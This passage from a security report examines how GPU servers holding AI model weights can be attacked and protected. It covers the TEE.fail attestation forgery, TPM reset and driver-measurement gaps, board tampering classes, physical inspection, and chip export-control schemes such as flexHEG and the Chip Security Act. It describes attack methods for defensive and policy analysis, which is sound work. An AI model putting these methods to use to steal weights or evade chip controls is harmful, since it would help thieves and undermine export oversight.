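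The CPU encrypts data before storing it in its memory chips. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the attack, explains that the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result. The researchers recorded the traffic with a device placed between the CPU and its memory, then used the repetitions to work out a key that the CPU uses to certify its attestation reports. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's own system rated it as trusted.

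Anyone with the key could sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no protection at all. The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. An attacker seeking the weights of a leading model could easily afford either.

The attack also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. Normally, the CPU's report shows that a protected virtual machine is genuine, and the tenant relies on that virtual machine to check the GPU and encrypt the data sent to it. The researchers forged the CPU's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran a programming tool and a chat interface for a language model without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's check. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on the CPU's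 protected virtual machine as its "trust anchor".

A company could therefore receive a valid report from a real NVIDIA GPU and then send its weights to an unprotected machine. It would have to check the CPU and GPU together, and the result would be only as reliable as the weaker of the two.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem in existing products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected generations of its server CPUs and repeats that its protection does not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. The researchers had also extracted signing keys from a program in a virtual machine protected by AMD's technology, despite a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted data from other software.

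According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of current CPUs with an update. Intel's server design uses weaker encryption so that it can protect up to 1 TB of memory. Its earlier design for PCs had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB.

Intel could revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovered the theft. The firmware measurements wouldn't reveal it, because the device only records traffic and leaves them correct. Protecting the signing key better wouldn't be enough either, because the researchers also read another program's secret directly from protected memory.

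Location therefore matters even when every report is valid. After two similar attacks on older CPUs, Intel advised verifiers to find out how well a machine is physically protected, and said owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are now adopting location checks or lists of approved CPUs in secure buildings. These lists need to track each CPU from early on, because someone who extracted its key before it reached the secure building could still sign reports in its name.

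### Changes after the measurement

A report describes what the device measured, which may have changed since. An attacker can change the code after one check and restore it before the next. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of electricity meters that send false readings between checks. The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule, because the malware can erase itself when a request for a report arrives.

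RATA adds a small circuit that detects every change to program memory. It records the time of the latest change in a place software can't alter, and the signed report includes that time. The table shows an attack between two checks.

| Time | What happens | Hash | Latest change on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | First check | Correct | Last month |
| 11:00 | Attacker installs altered code | Wrong, but nobody asks | 11:00 |
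| 15:00 | Attacker restores the original | Correct | 15:00 |
| 17:00 | Second check | Correct | 15:00 |

The hash at 17:00 is correct, but nobody authorised the change at 15:00, so the verifier can detect that something happened. This version needs a reliable clock. Another version works without one, but the device must then check that each request comes from the real verifier.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built RATA, which records when code last changed, for tiny controllers that have at most about 64 KB of memory and run code only from a fixed area. A GPU server loads new programs into its main memory all the time, so the time of the latest change there would be little help in detecting tampering. The idea suits the flash better, because firmware should change only during updates. A security chip that already filters writes to the flash could record when the code last changed,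 but it would miss changes made directly to the flash chip.

A TPM can also hold an outdated or false record. Attestation relies on the CPU and the TPM restarting together, so that trusted start-up code records the first measurement. Harrison and colleagues describe attacks in which somebody with physical access restarts only one of them. An attacker who restarts only the TPM can fill it with false measurements. Restarting only the CPU can let altered software run while the TPM still holds the good measurements from the previous start.

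Harrison and colleagues argue that the real weakness is that the TPM accepts measurements from whatever is connected to it, not the separate restart. A better design would make the CPU prove its identity before the TPM accepts its measurements. On NVIDIA's switch trays, false values in the TPM should differ from the eRoT's separate measurement of the firmware.

A verifier could also recognise a program by the power it uses. In *Attestation Waves*, a sensor inside a chip recorded small changes in voltage while a processor on the same chip ran a program. A verifier could compare the recording with stored examples, and Delgado-Lozano and colleagues report that a few recordings were enough to identify a program. They tested this on a development board, using the Linux kernel in place of the protected software that would control the sensor. A GPU server runs many workloads at once, so someone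 would have to show that the method works there.

### Driver code that nobody measured

The user who described Hopper's attestation steps on NVIDIA's forum found another gap by accident while working on a different project. The user had modified the NVIDIA kernel module, the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the operating system. The modified module loaded, and the GPU still passed verification against NVIDIA's "driver" reference file.

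According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver itself. When the driver starts, it loads several pieces of firmware onto the GPU. The GPU measures this firmware, its boot firmware and its fuses, and signs the result. The reference file's name is misleading because the file covers the firmware that the driver loads.

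The driver helps set up the encrypted connection between the CPU and the GPU, so an altered driver could expose the connection's keys. Someone who can change the software in a tenant's virtual machine could therefore steal model weights while the GPU's attestation report stays correct.

The remedy is to measure the driver from the CPU's side, and two Linux features can help. IMA records a hash of each file before the system uses it, and dm-verity checks each block read from a disk against a set of hashes. The CPU's report can then show whether the virtual machine started from the expected image and loaded the expected driver. The verifier needs its own reference values for both, because NVIDIA's files don't contain them. The remedy fails if an attacker can forge the CPU's report, which TEE.fail showed is possible.

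### Six kinds of weakness on a circuit board

TEE.fail and the TPM attacks exploit the connections between chips. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty such attacks, examined what protection each system had lacked, and sorted the attacks into six classes.

| Class | What the designer failed to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check stored code and data | Researchers replaced a voting machine's firmware with a chess program |
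| 2 | Encrypt secrets that leave a chip | The original Xbox sent a decryption key between two chips in plain form |
| 3 | Check the identity of a connected part | A replacement phone screen recorded the user's touches and sent false ones |
| 4 | Detect changes to data that enters a chip | An implant replaced a TPM's random numbers with numbers the attacker knew |
| 5 | Limit what an untrusted part can do | A BMC gave administrator rights to anything attached to its console |
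| 6 | Nothing, because cryptography can't help | A few added components switched off a cooling fan |

Class 6 covers attacks on circuits too simple to run a cryptographic protocol. GPU servers have many such circuits, including power regulators, reset lines and fans. An attacker who targets them can stop a server from working. Stealing weights this way would be harder, but a regulator or reset line could help an attacker cause a fault during a signature check.

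The review distinguishes chip tampering from board tampering. Chip tampering changes or probes the silicon and metal inside a chip, so that it no longer works as its maker described. Board tampering leaves the chips intact and manipulates the signals that enter or leave them. By this definition, fault injection is board tampering, because the error occurs in an unmodified chip.

A board has at most a few thousand components, whereas a chip can have more than a billion transistors, and an attacker would have to work out which ones to change. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend treating each chip as a safe area once it has proved its identity. If the chips encrypt everything that passes between them and detect any change, an attacker can't use an implant on the board to read the data or alter it unnoticed, whatever the implant's size or position, and would have to tamper with the inside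 of a chip instead.

Their evidence is that most of the systems in the review had little or no such protection. Apart from some small devices that were broken by voltage faults, the only systems that tried to keep out attackers with access to the board and failed were the original Xbox and the Xbox 360. Microsoft corrected the mistakes for the Xbox One and the last version of the Xbox 360. According to the review, no successful board attack on either is known. The Xbox One keeps its secrets in a separate processor that the main CPU can't read, and it encrypts the memory of each virtual machine with a different key.

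This argument is convincing for firmware signature checks, which would stop Hudson's implant and most other flash attacks, but it needs a qualification for memory encryption. Server CPUs now also encrypt each tenant's memory with a separate key, which is the right principle, but Chuang and colleagues still extracted secrets from them because the encryption revealed when data repeated. Intel's standard server encryption also doesn't detect changes made by someone with physical access, though its earlier design for PCs did. A buyer therefore has to ask how strong a server's memory encryption is, as well as whether it has any.

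TPMs have a similar problem. The current standard allows encrypted and authenticated messages between the TPM and the CPU, but Harrison and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that hardly any TPM drivers used this option.

### Measuring, photographing and enclosing the board

Physical checks can protect the parts in class 6 and show that somebody has added a component, which cryptography can't do. Electrical methods measure properties such as how much a circuit resists a changing current, or how signals reflect along a wire. An added chip or probe should change these values slightly. Cameras show colours, textures and markings on components, and X-rays show connections and parts hidden between the layers of a board. A tamper-sensing enclosure surrounds the sensitive parts and detects attempts to get through it.

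| Method | When it works | Does it need a trusted sample? |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical measurement with laboratory instruments | Only at the moment of the test | Some methods do |
| Electrical sensors built into the board | All the time, once switched on | Some methods do |
| Photographs and X-rays | Usually only at the moment of the inspection | Usually |
| Tamper-sensing enclosure | All the time, while it is active | No, but nobody must have altered the board before it was enclosed |

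A trusted sample, meaning a board the tester knows to be genuine, is often hard to get, because a manufacturer who altered every board would also have altered the sample. Some methods instead compare a board with its own earlier measurements, but these can't find anything added before the first measurement. A buyer worried about tampering at the factory therefore needs an independent sample or a detailed design from the manufacturer.

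Inspecting a server on delivery helps against someone who opened it during shipping, but not against a technician who opens it a month later, unless the owner inspects it again. A built-in sensor or an enclosure is better suited to protecting against later access, and to a server in someone else's building.

There is little evidence about how well these physical checks work. In their review, Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs a board, and no thorough study of how much genuine boards vary with manufacturing differences or temperature. Researchers usually report which test cases their method caught, but each team chooses different cases, so nobody can compare the results. The review gives no detection rate that a buyer could rely on.

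False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. Suppose a buyer inspects 10,000 boards, including ten altered ones, with a method that catches 90% of altered boards and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. The method flags nine altered boards and about 100 genuine ones, so only about one in twelve flagged boards is altered. Experts then have to examine every flagged board, as D'Antoine did with the suspicious inductor on a Supermicro board.

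For these reasons, Harrison and colleagues advise designers to start with cryptography and add physical checks for what it doesn't cover. They also criticise researchers who justify new inspection methods by citing attacks that a signature check would have stopped. Buyers can follow the same order by making sure a GPU server checks its firmware before they have it X-rayed.

### The owner as attacker

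An owner can open the case whenever they like, keep the server on a workbench for a year and break several machines to learn how to attack the next one. They also control the building, so guards and locked rooms won't stop them. Inspecting the server on delivery doesn't help either, because the owner can tamper with it afterward.

Games console makers accepted this and decided how expensive an attack had to be. Microsoft didn't worry about tampering inside the Xbox One's chips, because it would cost an attacker more than several games. A more expensive attack could still be worthwhile against GPUs, because a state that wants to run smuggled hardware could use it on thousands of machines.

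Some governments have become interested in this problem because they want to enforce rules on AI chips after the sale. A rule might require a chip to stay in an approved country, or limit the kind of model that people can train on it. The chip's owner may be the person who wants to break the rule.

Such a rule is implemented in firmware. If the owner could install their own firmware, they might copy the key that signs the GPU's location replies onto an ordinary computer near the approved location, then move the GPU anywhere. If they could reinstall firmware from before the rule existed, the GPU wouldn't take part in location checks. Enforcing the rule therefore requires both a signature check and anti-rollback protection, and the owner must not be able to bypass either.

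The owner can also simply disconnect the GPU from the network. A rule needs some consequence for silence, such as a permit that expires.

### What flexHEG expects from firmware

In *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) examine how chips could enforce rules of this kind. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), has two main parts. A "guarantee processor" monitors how the AI chip is used and checks whether that use follows the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both the processor and the AI chip from tampering.

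If the rule is meant to verify what somebody did, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, because an owner who wants to cheat in secret would have to open many devices and hope that no inspector looks at them. If the rule is meant to guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before an attacker reaches its keys. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about discovery could open the devices and carry on.

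Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update may be able to make existing chips require regular authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. If each permit lasts 30 days and the authority learns that an owner has moved a GPU to a forbidden country, it can refuse to renew the permit, and the GPU will stop within 30 days. The chip needs a clock that the owner can't set back, and accurate timekeeping is one of the study's requirements.

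The authority could also ask for evidence before renewing a permit, such as a signed record of how the chips were used. This would enforce a rule about future use without requiring new hardware.

Petrie and Aarne don't expect firmware alone to withstand a determined owner. They warn that a well-timed voltage fault can make a chip without suitable protection accept unsigned firmware. They also point out that outsiders would struggle to confirm what firmware does on a chip whose design is secret. The firmware update would also need a signature from the company that makes the part that runs it, which might not be the AI chip's designer, because other companies make some of the parts around the chip.

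New hardware would be stronger but slow to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. The study's goal was to have systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, so firmware and parts added to existing servers are the only options near that date. However, an owner can separate added parts from the chip more easily.

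Firmware rules would probably make smuggling more expensive and less reliable for ordinary resellers. They would mostly just delay a state with a laboratory, unless inspectors could also examine the machines.

### The Chip Security Act

US legislators have chosen a more flexible approach than chip-enforced permits. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

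News reports differ on how much the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release from a House committee that supports the bill, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, accepts some existing business practices, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some rules.

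*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanism to require.

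Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the bill: inspections, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips. The statements are called attestations, but they involve no cryptography. Only the location signals would depend on firmware that the owner can't replace.

Inspections avoid that problem, but Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" visits needn't be random or at short notice, so an owner could move things before the inspectors arrive. The objection seems right, because an inspector who comes on a known date can count the chips but learns little about where they were the week before.

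Public accounts conflict on whether chips can report their location. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's staff had privately said the company could do it. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't answer the magazine's questions. Foster's account is physically plausible for a rough location, but it is harder to build a location signal that also resists tampering by the chip's owner.

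The bill has not yet become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026, the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with few changes. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for decades. The committee's version would then give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps this deadline and becomes law by the end of 2026, exporters may not have to comply until late 2027.
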